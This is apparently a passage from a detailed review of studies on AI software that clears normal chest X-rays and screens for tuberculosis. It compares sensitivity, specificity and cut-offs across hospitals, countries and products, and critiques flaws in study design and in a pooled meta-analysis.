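The results by manufacturer have the same weakness. Clearance rates ran from 9.7% on Kodak machines to 26% on Carestream ones. Among the X-rays it cleared, the software made no misses in 117 from Carestream, 12 in 187 from Samsung and 3 in 38 from Philips. The paper's interval for the share of misses among cleared Philips X-rays runs from 2% to 23%. Dyer and colleagues say the evidence gives "a good level of confidence" that the software is robust to changes of manufacturer. But each make was used at different hospitals and on different patients, and the paper doesn't separate the effects of those differences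 from the effect of the machine. If one make's X-rays came mostly from young outpatients, its figures would look good regardless of how the machine affected the image.

The paper also compares the software's NPV of 96% with 89.1% for individual radiologists. The comparison unfairly favours the software, because the radiologists had to judge every X-ray, while the software classifies only the easiest fifth. A better point in its favour is that one of the first two radiologists had also called each of the 28 missed X-rays normal, so none of the misses was obvious. The company later reported in *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023) that the software removed about 20% of X-rays from radiologists' work in live use at two NHS trusts.

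### Four Danish hospitals

Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink on consecutive X-rays of adults from January 2020. These patients were sicker, with a median age of 69, and 40% had a critical abnormality. Sensitivity was 99.1% and specificity was 28%. Ten of the 130 X-rays that ChestLink cleared were misses, which is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 14%.

Only one of the ten misses was critical. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023) describes the patient as a 44-year-old man with chest pain and shortness of breath. A CT scan confirmed his very faint pneumonia five hours later. The radiologist on duty had also reported his X-ray as normal. The panel rated the other nine findings as unremarkable, including an extra rib in the neck and slight wear of the spine.

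The radiologists' original reports had a sensitivity of 72.3% for any abnormality and 93.5% for critical ones, compared with ChestLink's 99.8% for critical ones. Many of the reports' apparent misses were probably harmless findings that the radiologists didn't think worth mentioning.

The group's second study, from 2024, covered 1,961 patients from the first twelve days of the same month, so many of them may appear in both studies. The researchers used a commercial product for a purpose its maker had not intended. The vendor rescaled the product's scores for 85 findings and took the highest as a score for "remarkableness". Harmless findings from an agreed list counted as normal. HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray* gives the specificity at three cut-offs, and the rest of this table follows from those figures.

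| Sensitivity | Specificity | Normal cleared | Abnormal cleared | Clearance rate | Miss share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 24.5% | 179 | 1 | 9% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 47.1% | 344 | 12 | 18% | 3.4% |
| 98% | 52.7% | 385 | 24 | 21% | 5.9% |

The last step, from 99% to 98% sensitivity, is a poor trade-off because 12 of the 53 additional X-rays it clears (23%) are abnormal. The average miss share is only 5.9% because it includes all the easy X-rays that the stricter cut-offs had already cleared.

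At the 99% cut-off, the software forwarded 97.5% of abnormal X-rays with one finding, 99.1% of those with two, and all 544 with three or more. This is the spectrum effect within one dataset. In a clinic where abnormal patients usually have only one finding, the same cut-off would probably give a sensitivity closer to 97.5% than to 99%.

The researchers also compared the severity of the software's misses with that of the radiologists'. The original reports had a sensitivity of 87.2%, with 158 misses. When the researchers set the software to make the same number, 27 of its misses were critical, about twice as many as in the reports. Louis Plesner, the lead author, suggested to RSNA that radiologists interpret findings in light of the patient's situation, which the software doesn't have information about. To bring critical misses down to the radiologists' level of about 1%, the software needed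 a sensitivity of 95.4%, according to Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads*. A hospital should therefore require higher sensitivity from software than from its radiologists.

The researchers chose all three cut-offs in the table using the same X-rays on which they then measured specificity. The results therefore show the trade-off available in that sample, but don't establish that a cut-off which gave 99% in Denmark would give 99% anywhere else. Plesner called for a prospective trial of one of the cut-offs before wide use.

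### Hospital patients, primary care and health checks

Cut-offs are easier to judge in two studies of Lunit INSIGHT CXR3. Schalekamp and colleagues ran version 3.1.4.4 on X-rays taken at two Dutch hospitals over two weeks in October 2016. They chose their conservative cut-off to give 95% sensitivity on those same X-rays, so only the resulting specificity of 53% was a finding.

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Identification of Normal Chest Radiographs*, picked two cut-offs, 5 and 10, on 1,280 images from Lunit's own validation data, where neither missed a visible abnormality. They then used version 3.5.8.8 of the software to test both cut-offs on X-rays from 5,887 people who had come for health checks at three Korean centres in 2018. At 10, the software cleared 42.9% of the normal X-rays and missed 14 of the 405 abnormal ones (3.5%). At 5, it cleared 19.7%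 and missed 5. Misses at 10 were modestly more common than on Lunit's data, but because only 6.9% of all the X-rays were abnormal, abnormal ones made up just 0.6% of those cleared. The share of abnormal X-rays ranged from 3.7% to 9.8% across the centres, but the published misses are totals for all three.

According to Oxipit, ChestLink's nine confirmed misses in the Finnish primary care study were four slightly enlarged hearts, four cases of slightly increased shadowing in the lungs and one small collection of fluid. Schalekamp and colleagues object that experts looked again only at X-rays on which the software and the original report disagreed, so if both had overlooked the same tumour, the study would have counted that X-ray as correctly cleared.

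The British evaluation *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* tested qXR version 3.2, made by the Indian company Qure.ai, on X-rays that GPs and outpatient clinics of the Frimley Health trust requested between November 2022 and January 2023. The software cleared 348 of 522 X-rays, and the panel called two of those abnormal. One of those two patients had a normal CT scan, so the software may have been right. The other had lung cancer, and version 4.0 detected the nodule when the researchers ran it on the same X-ray.

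At the maker's cut-off of 0.5, specificity was 76%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.15 would have caught both of the abnormal X-rays missed at 0.5, but reduced specificity to 52%. The researchers worked this out after seeing the results, and with only 64 abnormal X-rays they could not say what the lower cut-off would miss at another trust. Employees of Qure.ai co-wrote this study, and an employee of Lunit co-wrote the Korean one.

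### Diseases that were missing from the training data

A hospital can also see patients with a disease that was missing from the software's training data. Nabulsi, Sellergren and colleagues tested this at Google in *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs* (2021). They trained a research system on about 250,000 X-rays from five Indian cities, which included no COVID-19 cases and from which they had removed known tuberculosis cases. They then tested it on X-rays from patients with those two diseases.

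The system ranked tuberculosis well, with AUCs of 0.95 and 0.97 on two public collections. For COVID-19, the AUCs at two hospitals in Chicago were 0.68 and 0.65. At the second hospital, the system classified 59 of 605 patients as normal, but 26 of those 59 had the virus, so the NPV was 56%.

Part of the failure comes from testing the system on whether the patient had COVID-19 rather than whether the X-ray was abnormal. Many people with COVID-19 have a normal chest X-ray, so the system can be right to clear the image of an infected patient. Between a quarter and a third of the patients without the virus had some other abnormality, which the system was right to forward. When the researchers asked only whether the image was abnormal, the AUC rose to 0.86 at both hospitals. The distinction matters when a classifier is used to clear normal images, because a doctor who reads "normal" during an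 outbreak may conclude that the patient is not infected.

The success with tuberculosis is also limited, because the disease leaves shadows, cavities and fluid that resemble those of other lung diseases, and the training data contained many examples of these. Nabulsi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested unseen diseases, not unseen kinds of image. They also removed tuberculosis cases by searching the text of reports, so some unrecognised cases may have remained in the training data.

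Nabulsi and colleagues did not expect one cut-off to suit every setting, so for each kind of dataset they took 200 local X-rays and looked for a cut-off with 95% sensitivity. The tuberculosis cut-off, set on images from the first collection, gave 90% sensitivity on the rest of that collection and 98% on the second. Specificity fell from 80% to 63% because people without tuberculosis scored higher at the second site. For COVID-19, sensitivity fell from 97% at the hospital that supplied the 200 images to 91% at the other. The researchers say that the cut-offs "generalized well" and that choosing one separately for each site would probably help. Their description is fair for a tool that decides which X-rays a radiologist reads first. But if nobody reads the X-rays it clears, the share of infected patients missed triples, from 3% to 9%.

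Their two general datasets show that the AUC is a poor guide to what share of the cleared X-rays are normal. The AUC was 0.87 on X-rays from the Indian hospitals and 0.94 on an American collection, but the NPV was 98% on the Indian data and 85% on the American data, where 71% of X-rays were abnormal, compared with 24% in the Indian data.

### A pooled review and its explanation

In January 2026, Vasilev and colleagues pooled 11 studies of software that sorts chest X-rays, including the first Danish study and the Dutch, Korean and Google ones. Sensitivity ranged from 67% to 99.9% across the studies, and specificity from 28% to 100%. Pooled sensitivity was 97.8% and pooled specificity was 94.8%, with an interval of 53% to 99.7% for specificity. They nevertheless concluded that such systems are "ready to be implemented in clinical practice".

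The analysis also offers an explanation for the spread. Dividing the studies into those of the general population and those of hospital patients accounted for 100% of the variation between studies. If that were true, transfer would be almost solved, since a buyer would only have to ask which kind of patients the software would be used on.

The review's own table contradicts it. The model estimates a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 100% for the general population, based on three studies. The table gives a specificity of 47.9% for the Korean study and a sensitivity of 66.7% for one from India. Only the third, a Moscow study that Vasilev also led, has figures like the model's. It has so many X-rays and so few recorded errors that a model weighting studies by their precision would give its sensitivity about ten thousand times the weight of either of the others, which may explain the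 model's estimate. A footnote elsewhere in the review concedes that the range of clearance rates "cannot be fully explained by inter-population variability".

The Moscow figures are themselves strange. According to the table, the software forwarded 260,058 X-rays and every one was abnormal, which would mean that 45% of people attending preventive check-ups had an abnormal chest. The review's introduction gives the usual share as 1% to 20%. If 20% had been abnormal, about 145,000 of the forwarded X-rays would have been false alarms and the specificity would have been about 68%, in line with other products.

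Other rows have errors that readers can check against the original studies. The review reconstructed the counts for all but two of the studies from their published percentages. For the Korean study, it lists 632 abnormal X-rays correctly forwarded and 18 missed. It seems to have counted the clear cases twice, since Yoo and colleagues had 405 X-rays with visible abnormalities, including 227 that were clearly visible, and these two numbers add up to 632. The 18 misses are likewise the sum of 14 and 4. The specificity should be 42.9%. For the Dutch study, the review lists 225 abnormal X-rays, but Schalekamp and colleagues counted 1,191. For a 2021 study led by Dyer, it lists only 10 normal X-rays forwarded by the software, for a specificity of 98.3%. In the nine-hospital study the following year, red dot forwarded 1,079 of 1,802 normal X-rays.

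The review's clearance rates also contain errors. The 28% it lists for Plesner and colleagues is a specificity, and it lists 53% for the Dutch study, where the software cleared 18.8% of all X-rays at that cut-off. The review's "weighted average" of 42.3% is the unweighted average of the table's twelve rows. Weighting by the number of X-rays would give about 77%, nearly all of it from three very large studies.

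Population does affect the clearance rate, which has to rise with the share of normal X-rays. But studies of the general population and of hospital patients also differed in product, cut-off, definition of normal and source of truth. Eleven studies are too few to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of population, even with correct counts. The review's rating of its evidence as low certainty is easier to defend than its conclusion.

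### Seven products on the same X-rays

Testing several products on the same patients can separate the effect of the product from that of the population. Ahmed Maiter and colleagues did this at Sheffield Teaching Hospitals in a study that appeared in May 2026, running seven commercial products on 5,235 consecutive X-rays that GPs had requested between July 2020 and February 2021. Each product had to find lung tumours, a narrower task than clearing normal X-rays. The researchers checked the results against the records of the hospital's cancer team, which had confirmed lung cancer with a visible tumour in 72 patients.

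Sensitivity ranged from 20.8% (15 of the 72 cancers) to 77.8% (56 of 72), and specificity from 58.9% to 98.4%. Hall (2026), in *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software*, lists the versions, which include qXR 4.1 and ChestEye 2.6, from the makers of ChestLink. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Tools Show Wide Accuracy Gap in UK Study* reports that the products frequently flagged different patients as suspicious, so two products with similar sensitivities could still miss different people.

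Maiter and colleagues attribute the variation to the models and not to prevalence, because they saw similar patterns in all the patients and in the 72 with cancer. That seems right, since the patients, machine and reference standard were the same for every model. The variation undermines any pooled figure for "AI", including the review's, and makes a good result for one company's software weak evidence about another's, even at the same hospital. The study used X-rays from a single machine at one centre, so it does not show whether the best product in Sheffield would be the best elsewhere.

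The NPVs hardly reflect these differences, ranging from 98.7% to 99.7% in *Commercial AI Varies in Lung Cancer Detection*. A program that cleared every patient would have had an NPV of 98.6%, because only 1.4% of the patients had a visible cancer. When the condition is this rare, a vendor can advertise an NPV of nearly 99% for software that misses most cancers.

### What stored X-rays leave out

A stored collection of X-rays differs from the stream of patients a hospital sees. Dyer and colleagues selected X-rays to balance age groups and machines, so their sample lacked the normal mix of NHS patients. The Dutch study started with two weeks of consecutive X-rays, then excluded 36% of them. About half of the excluded X-rays were repeats of the same patients, and most of the others were bedside images or X-rays of children. In use, software has to recognise and forward images it is not meant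 to judge, and a test that removes such images beforehand cannot show whether it does. Yoo and colleagues included only people who had a CT scan within a month of the X-ray.

Recent studies still make such selections. *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays* (2025) tested the Brazilian product TRIA at a São Paulo hospital and found a sensitivity of 92.2% and a specificity of 68.5% for the commercial version. The researchers had gathered the abnormal X-rays by searching reports for seven words, such as "nodule" and "effusion", so an X-ray showing only a broken rib was unlikely to be included. Even a truly consecutive sample covers a short period. In the second Danish study it was twelve days, which is too short to show the effect of a new season, a new machine or a software update.

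Tests on stored X-rays also show little about what happens to patients, because nobody acted on the software's output. No doctor sent a patient home because of it, and no radiologist read the remaining X-rays differently because the easy ones had gone. Even accurate software can fail to help patients. In the LungIMPACT trial at five NHS trusts, AI moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue, which sped up reporting but did not significantly shorten the time to a cancer diagnosis (UCLH, 2026). That trial tested the order of reading, and radiologists still read the X-rays. The software and the radiologists' reports disagreed on 30.3% of the trial's X-rays. Expert radiologists reviewed the disagreements and found something that needed action in 23.9% of them (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*).

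Most of these tests judged the software against another reading of the same image. Radiologists can correct each other's oversights this way, but they cannot label abnormalities that none of them can see. In Sheffield, the original reports, most of them written by thoracic specialists, had identified a tumour in only 59.7% of the patients with visible cancer. A study that took those reports as the truth would have counted the other patients' X-rays as normal and scored software as correct for clearing them.

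*Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* paired 1,707 X-rays with CT scans and found that only 55.4% of the abnormalities on CT were visible on the X-ray. Like Yoo and colleagues, it measured sensitivity on the visible abnormalities alone. This is a reasonable way to judge the software, which cannot find what the image does not show, but it leaves out disease that still matters to the patient. The Korean study used CT scans and medical records to identify 618 people with an abnormality that needed attention. For 213 of them, no reader could see it on the X-ray, and the study counted them as normal. These 213 included six of the study's 24 patients with lung cancer, so if the software called those six X-rays normal, the study scored it as correct.

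## Tuberculosis software tested against sputum results across countries

Tests of tuberculosis software can avoid this problem because people with tuberculosis of the lungs usually have the bacteria in their sputum, so researchers can check for the disease without relying on the X-ray. A laboratory can try to grow the bacteria from a sample, called a culture, which takes weeks, or look for their DNA with an automated test such as Xpert Ultra, which takes hours. If the software clears someone whose sputum tests positive, that counts as a miss, even if no radiologist could have seen anything on the X-ray. Researchers can also run several products on the same images, as Maiter and colleagues did in Sheffield.

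Sputum tests are sometimes wrong too. Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, studied 501 South Africans with tuberculosis. Xpert Ultra and culture were both positive for 247 of them, Xpert Ultra alone for 158, and culture alone for 96. A study that relied on culture alone would have counted the 158 as free of tuberculosis. Many healthy people also cannot cough up a sample, so researchers have to decide whom to test, and that decision can greatly change the results.

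### One set of X-rays, two kinds of truth

The International Organization for Migration (IOM) X-rays refugees and immigrants before they leave for the United States. In *Diagnostic accuracy of three computer-aided detection systems for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis*, Gelaw, Kik and colleagues (2023) ran three products on 2,812 of these X-rays from 18 countries. They compared the scores with expert radiologists' readings and, for the 1,769 people with a recent sputum result, with that result.

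| | AUC against radiologists | AUC against sputum |
|---|---|---|
| CAD4TB, version 6 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Lunit INSIGHT, version 4.9.0 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| qXR, version 2 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

CAD4TB and Lunit did equally well when compared with radiologists, but CAD4TB came last when tested against sputum results. Gelaw and colleagues suggest that CAD4TB may be better at finding old, healed tuberculosis, which radiologists mark as suspicious but which no longer produces bacteria, or that its developers may have trained it mainly on radiologists' labels. Either way, a program can learn what radiologists consider suspicious and still be poor at distinguishing people who have the disease from people who don't.

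The sputum results have a serious weakness of their own, because IOM's doctors usually asked for sputum only if the X-ray looked suspicious or the person seemed ill. Of the 1,236 people whose sputum was negative, 91% had an abnormal X-ray. The software therefore mostly had to distinguish tuberculosis from other X-rays that a radiologist had already found abnormal, which is much harder than distinguishing it from healthy chests. At cut-offs that forwarded about 90% of the people with tuberculosis, specificity was 54.5% for Lunit, 32.4% for qXR and 23% for CAD4TB. The expert radiologists forwarded 98.3% of the people with tuberculosis, but their specificity was only 13.7%.

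Another 866 people had no sputum result, and the radiologists saw no sign of tuberculosis on 826 of their X-rays. If all 826 were free of the disease and Lunit's cut-off cleared 90% of them, including them would raise Lunit's specificity from 54.5% to about 69%, with no change in the software. The reported sensitivity is probably too high, because people with tuberculosis and a normal-looking X-ray were unlikely to have a sputum test, and without one they could not be counted as misses.

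In the same study, qXR missed 43% of the migrants who had tuberculosis when used at 0.55, the cut-off Qure.ai recommended for routine screening. The cut-off had to be lowered to 0.29 to reach 90% sensitivity. The three products also did not always flag side views and other images that they were not designed to analyse.

### What the World Health Organization asks for

In 2014 the World Health Organization (WHO) set a minimum target for triage tests, which are quick tests used to decide which patients at a clinic need a proper tuberculosis test. A triage test should refer at least 90% of people with tuberculosis and clear at least 70% of those without it. The 90% minimum sensitivity is lower than the 97% to 99% reported for software that clears normal X-rays, but those figures mostly leave out disease that radiologists cannot see.

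WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) replaced the single target with three, written for developers of any kind of new test.

| Type of test | Minimum sensitivity and specificity | Optimal sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Used alone | 90% and 80% | 95% and 95% |
| Used with a second screening test | 90% and 60% | 95% and 85% |
| Cheap test for places that current tools don't reach | 60% and 98% | 70% and 98% |

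The main reason for the change is that countries now want to screen whole communities, where tuberculosis is much rarer than among patients at a clinic. If 100 of 10,000 people have the disease, a test that just meets the 2014 target sends 3,060 people for a sputum test, and only 2.9% of those have tuberculosis. Raising specificity to 80% reduces this to 2,070 people, of whom 4.3% have it. WHO's modellers were aiming for about 5%, because sputum tests have mostly been evaluated in groups where the disease is at least that common, and because each sputum test costs more than the screening. The cheap test would send only 258 people, but it would miss 40 of the 100 with tuberculosis instead of 10. WHO accepts missing more cases if the test reaches people who would otherwise not be tested.

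WHO also dropped the word "triage" and now calls both uses screening, but it insists that anyone with symptoms of tuberculosis should go straight to a diagnostic test. Under that rule, software should not be used to rule out tuberculosis in people with a persistent cough, although much of the best evidence about its accuracy comes from those patients.

### One cut-off in seven countries

The widest of these tests covered 3,927 adults in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam. All went to an outpatient clinic between 2021 and 2023 with a cough that had lasted at least two weeks. Everyone was asked for sputum whatever their X-ray showed, so the study avoids the migrant study's main weakness. A person counted as having tuberculosis if Xpert Ultra or a culture was positive, and as free of it only if Xpert Ultra and at least two cultures were negative. By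 this standard, 897 people (22.8%) had the disease.

FIND, a foundation in Geneva that evaluates diagnostic tests, ran five products on the X-rays. The vendors supplied the software free but had not trained it on any of the images and never saw them. For each product, the researchers found the cut-off that gave 90% sensitivity across all seven countries combined, then measured specificity at that cut-off. CAD4TB version 7 had the highest specificity, at 73.8%. qXR version 4 and Lunit's INSIGHT CXR also met the 2014 target of 70%, while DrAid, from Vietnam, had 67.9% and Genki, from India, had 64.8%. None reached the 80% set in the 2025 profiles for a test used alone, but all five passed the 60% set for a test used with another.

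The study's AUCs run from 0.774 to 0.819. The highest is exactly the average of CAD4TB's sensitivity and specificity at the chosen cut-off (90% and 73.8%), and the lowest is the same average for Genki (90% and 64.8%). An AUC equals this average when a test has only two possible scores, so the researchers seem to have calculated the AUCs from the forwarded-or-cleared result instead of the full range of scores. If so, the published AUCs understate how well the products rank patients, and comparing them with AUCs from other studies would be misleading.

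CAD4TB's cut-off was 36.31 on a scale of 0 to 100. When the researchers applied it to each country separately, sensitivity ranged from 80% in Tanzania to 95.5%, and specificity from 67% to 83.6%. Average sensitivity was fixed at 90%, so some countries had to fall below that unless all were identical. Only South Africa met both the sensitivity and specificity targets, with 93.3% and 71.6%.

The other products did not all do worse in the same countries. In Vietnam, qXR and DrAid had a lower specificity than they had overall, while INSIGHT CXR and Genki had a higher one. DrAid's developers work in Vietnam, yet its specificity was better in India. In Madagascar, specificity was lower for every product except DrAid. How well a product works in a country evidently depends on how the X-rays of patients there differ from those its developer used.

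### When moving the cut-off is enough

The researchers then gave each country and each group of patients its own cut-off, again chosen for 90% sensitivity. This restores both sensitivity and specificity if the old cut-off was the only problem. If the software's ranking of patients has worsened, a new cut-off can restore one only by lowering the other.

| Group, with its own CAD4TB cut-off | Specificity at 90% sensitivity |
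|---|---|
| Everyone | 73.8% |
| Vietnam, South Africa and Madagascar | 76.7% to 80.9% |
| Philippines, Uganda and India | 64.4% to 68.3% |
| Tanzania | 47.6% |
| Men | 73% |
| Women | 63.8% |
| People who had tuberculosis before | 58.2% |
| People with HIV | 46% |

Vietnam and Madagascar are the clearest cases of a cut-off that did not transfer. At 36.31, CAD4TB flagged too many healthy people there, but its sensitivity was above 90%, so the researchers could raise the cut-off and bring specificity well above the target. A hospital in either country that had judged the software by its specificity at 36.31 would have underestimated it.

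The opposite happened in Tanzania, where raising sensitivity from 80% back to 90% meant referring more than half of the people without tuberculosis for further testing. About 75% of the Tanzanian patients with a positive Xpert Ultra result had a low level of bacteria in their sputum, compared with 44% in the study as a whole. Milder disease tends to leave fainter marks on an X-ray, so this looks like the spectrum effect. The product was also partly responsible, because qXR reached a specificity of 64% on the same patients.

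These figures are based on few people. The confidence interval for Tanzania's 80% sensitivity was wide enough to include 90%, which suggests that only a few dozen Tanzanians in the study had tuberculosis. If so, the difference between 80% and 90% is a handful of patients, and the drop in specificity to 47.6% depends on how low those patients happened to score.

The results for HIV and for earlier tuberculosis are more convincing, because the groups were larger (505 and 831 people) and the reasons are well understood. In people with HIV, tuberculosis often involves few bacteria and causes less visible damage, so their scores are low and sensitivity is lower. People who have had tuberculosis before often have scars, which raise the scores of those who are now healthy. No product reached 70% specificity in either group. The highest specificity was 53% in people with HIV (qXR) and 58.2% in people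 with earlier tuberculosis (CAD4TB).

The lower specificity in people with HIV also raises the miss share, which is the share of people with a negative software result who have tuberculosis. At the study's overall prevalence and 90% sensitivity, the miss share is 3.8% with a specificity of 73.8%. It would be 6% with the 46% specificity found in people with HIV.

The cut-off explained part of the difference in performance between men and women. At 36.31, sensitivity was lower in women and specificity was lower in men, as expected if women generally score lower. Separate cut-offs corrected the low specificity in men. In women they restored sensitivity but reduced specificity to 63.8%, so the software must also have been worse at ranking women with tuberculosis above those without it. Diabetes made little difference, with CAD4TB's specificity at 69.4% in people who had it.

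CAD4TB did worst in patients with HIV and in those who had had tuberculosis before. South Africa had many patients in both groups, yet it was the only country where the software met the target at the common cut-off. Knowing which groups a clinic sees is evidently not enough to predict how well the software will do there.

As in the second Danish study, the researchers chose and tested the local cut-offs on the same people. If 50 patients in a country have tuberculosis and the cut-off is set to forward 45 of them, the sensitivity among future patients could plausibly be from 78% to 97%. The study's claim that at least one product met the target in most countries is even more optimistic, because it uses the best of five products in each country, chosen after seeing the results. A fair test would set the cut-off on some patients and test it on later patients.

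Even so, the local results change which product looks best. CAD4TB had the highest specificity in the pooled data, but when each country had its own cut-off, it met the target in only three countries, while INSIGHT CXR met it in five.

### Other patients, other results

Local cut-offs looked less promising in an earlier analysis. Tavaziva, Harris and Abid (2022), in *Chest X-ray Analysis With Deep Learning-Based Software as a Triage Test*, pooled individual patient records from studies in four countries. All the patients had gone to a clinic with symptoms. At 90% sensitivity, specificity was between 54% and 61% for CAD4TB version 6, Lunit and qXR version 2, and setting a cut-off for each country did not improve performance much. The seven-country study tested newer versions, which may account for some of the difference.

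Tavaziva and colleagues also split the patients by sputum smear, an older test in which a technician looks for bacteria under a microscope. The test is positive only when the sputum contains many bacteria. Sensitivity was 12 to 17 percentage points lower in patients with a negative smear, depending on the product. They conclude that users need cut-offs from their own patients, "stratified by HIV and smear status". A clinic can ask about HIV before it takes an X-ray, but it cannot know the smear result by then, because the software is meant to decide who gives sputum. At most, the clinic can estimate how many of its patients have few bacteria and set one cut-off accordingly.

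The largest comparison by number of products used X-rays from a national tuberculosis survey in South Africa. *Comparative Study Evaluates AI Products for Detecting Tuberculosis on Chest X-Rays* (Hall, 2024) reports that Zhi Zhen Qin of the Stop TB Partnership and colleagues ran 12 products on the X-rays of 774 people, 258 of whom had tuberculosis. Lunit's Insight CXR had the highest AUC, 0.902, followed by Nexus CXR at 0.897. At about 90% sensitivity, the five best products had specificities between 61.3% and 67.7%, so none quite met the 2014 target.

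In people over 55, sensitivity was lower than in younger adults, and specificity was lower than in people aged 15 to 34. The software therefore distinguished people with and without tuberculosis less well in the older group, and a new cut-off could not raise both sensitivity and specificity. AUCs were also lower in people with HIV, but the differences were not statistically significant. Only about 140 people in the study had HIV, so this is weak evidence of equal performance. All participants had symptoms or an abnormal X-ray, so they were unlike the general population that a survey is meant to describe.

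Scott and colleagues studied people whom health workers sought out in South African communities, most of whom would not have gone to a clinic. They combined five studies and compared 501 people who had tuberculosis with a random sample of 938 who did not. One of the five appears to be the survey that supplied Qin's X-rays, so the two results are not fully independent. They used CAD4TB version 7, as in the seven-country study.

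| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.4% | 44.9% |
| 10 | 85.4% | 54.1% |
| 17 | 80.2% | 64.6% |
| 24 | 76.2% | 70.6% |
| 50 (the developer's setting) | 62.1% | 89.7% |

At a cut-off of 36.31, CAD4TB had a sensitivity of 93.3% in South African clinic patients with a cough. In South African communities, the same version had a sensitivity of 76% at a cut-off of 24 and 62% at a cut-off of 50, so its sensitivity at 36.31 must have been between those two figures. A programme that used the clinic cut-off in the community would have missed at least three times as large a share of the people with tuberculosis as in the clinic.

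The community cases were probably milder, as 57% of them had no symptoms. The AUC was 0.79 in people without symptoms and 0.85 in those with them. (The paper gives the p-value as 0.0079 in the text and 0.079 in a figure, and the confidence intervals fit the smaller one.) The ranking was also worse in people with HIV, people over 55 and people who had had tuberculosis before, with AUCs of 0.76 or 0.77 in each group. A cut-off of 5 restores 90% sensitivity, but because a new cut-off doesn't improve the ranking, the software then flags more than half of the people without the disease.

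Some of that low specificity may again come from who was tested. Two of the five studies asked for sputum only from people with symptoms or an X-ray that a human reader or CAD had judged abnormal. The researchers also drew their sample after a first round of screening had excluded 31,704 of the 52,474 people as negative. In a representative sample of a community, more people would have normal X-rays, and the software would probably classify a larger share of healthy people as negative.

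The software still did at least as well as people. Expert readers who looked for any abnormality forwarded 85.6% of the people with tuberculosis and cleared 49.8% of the others, while CAD4TB at a cut-off of 10 forwarded 85.4% and cleared 54.1%. The software also tended to catch the patients most likely to spread the disease. Of 131 people with tuberculosis who had every test of infectiousness, 44 were probably infectious, and the software forwarded all 44 at a cut-off of 5. This definition of infectiousness partly favours the software, because one of the signs was a cavity visible on the X-ray.

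Scott and colleagues also estimated results for 10,000 people, of whom 100 have tuberculosis. Raising CAD4TB's cut-off from 5 to 50 would increase the number of people cleared from about 4,450 to about 8,900, and the number of patients missed from 10 to 38. Missed patients would still make up only 0.4% of those cleared, up from 0.2%, so this percentage obscures an almost fourfold rise in their number. A programme might still prefer the higher cut-off because, in the study's cost model, it lowers the cost for each person found and treated. Testing everyone with Xpert Ultra would find 65 of the 100 at $4,698 each. Using CAD4TB first would find 59 at $3,745 each with a cut-off of 5, and 40 at $2,207 each with a cut-off of 50. The model doesn't include people infected by the missed patients.

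Other lung diseases can lower specificity as much as old scars do. *Accuracy of digital chest x-ray analysis with artificial intelligence software* describes a test of qXR version 4 on patients admitted to a hospital in Lima. Among 387 patients with a cough or another risk factor, the software flagged 59 of the 65 with tuberculosis (91%) but cleared only 103 of the 322 without it (32%). In the seven-country study, the same version cleared at least 70% of people without the disease at almost the same sensitivity. The software found opacities in 81% of the Lima patients, which makes the difference unsurprising. Of the 109 people it cleared, 6 (5.5%) had tuberculosis.

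Put side by side, the studies show how far specificity moves when sensitivity stays at about 90%.

| People tested | Software | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic patients with a cough, seven countries | Five recent products | 65% to 74% |
| Clinic patients with symptoms, four countries | Three older versions | 54% to 61% |
| Participants in a South African survey | Best five of 12 products | 61% to 68% |
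| Community members in South Africa | CAD4TB version 7 | 45% |
| Hospital inpatients in Lima | qXR version 4 | 32% |
| US-bound migrants, most with suspicious X-rays | Three older versions | 23% to 55% |

The range reflects several factors, including software version, severity of disease, the health of the people without tuberculosis and the rules about who gave sputum. The best product also varied between studies. CAD4TB led in the seven-country study, while Lunit led in the South African survey and, when measured against sputum results, among the migrants. The software's weaknesses were much more consistent. In nearly every study that looked at people who had had tuberculosis before, the software performed worse on them. Most of the products in *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis*, an earlier test against Xpert results, also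 performed worse on this group, and the X-ray equipment affected some of them too.

### How WHO judges the products

WHO first recommended this kind of software in 2021, for people aged 15 and over. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains that its panel considered community screening and clinic patients separately, for reasons that later studies support. Tuberculosis may look different in people who have not sought care, so the software may need a different cut-off or may not reach the same accuracy. Prevalence is typically below 5% in screening and between 10% and 20% in clinics. Missing an illness is also ethically different when the person came for help than when a programme approached them.

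The panel saw results for three products without knowing their names, each set to 90% sensitivity. Results for both the software and the human readers varied so much between settings that WHO reported ranges instead of a single figure. It concluded that the software and the human readers differed little. The migrant study was part of this evidence. WHO extended the recommendation to any later product that an outside evaluation showed to be no worse than those three.

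In 2024, WHO invited manufacturers to submit their products for a common test. FIND scored them on an independent validation platform, and a WHO advisory group reviewed the results in January 2025. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reports that six products met the standard. WHO still does not recommend the software for children under 15. WHO's *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025), the policy statement behind the approvals, again reports separate results for community and clinic use. A common test like this is good at weeding out weak products, but each programme still needs to find its own cut-off, because the seven-country results show that a product can pass on average and still miss one patient in five in one of the countries.

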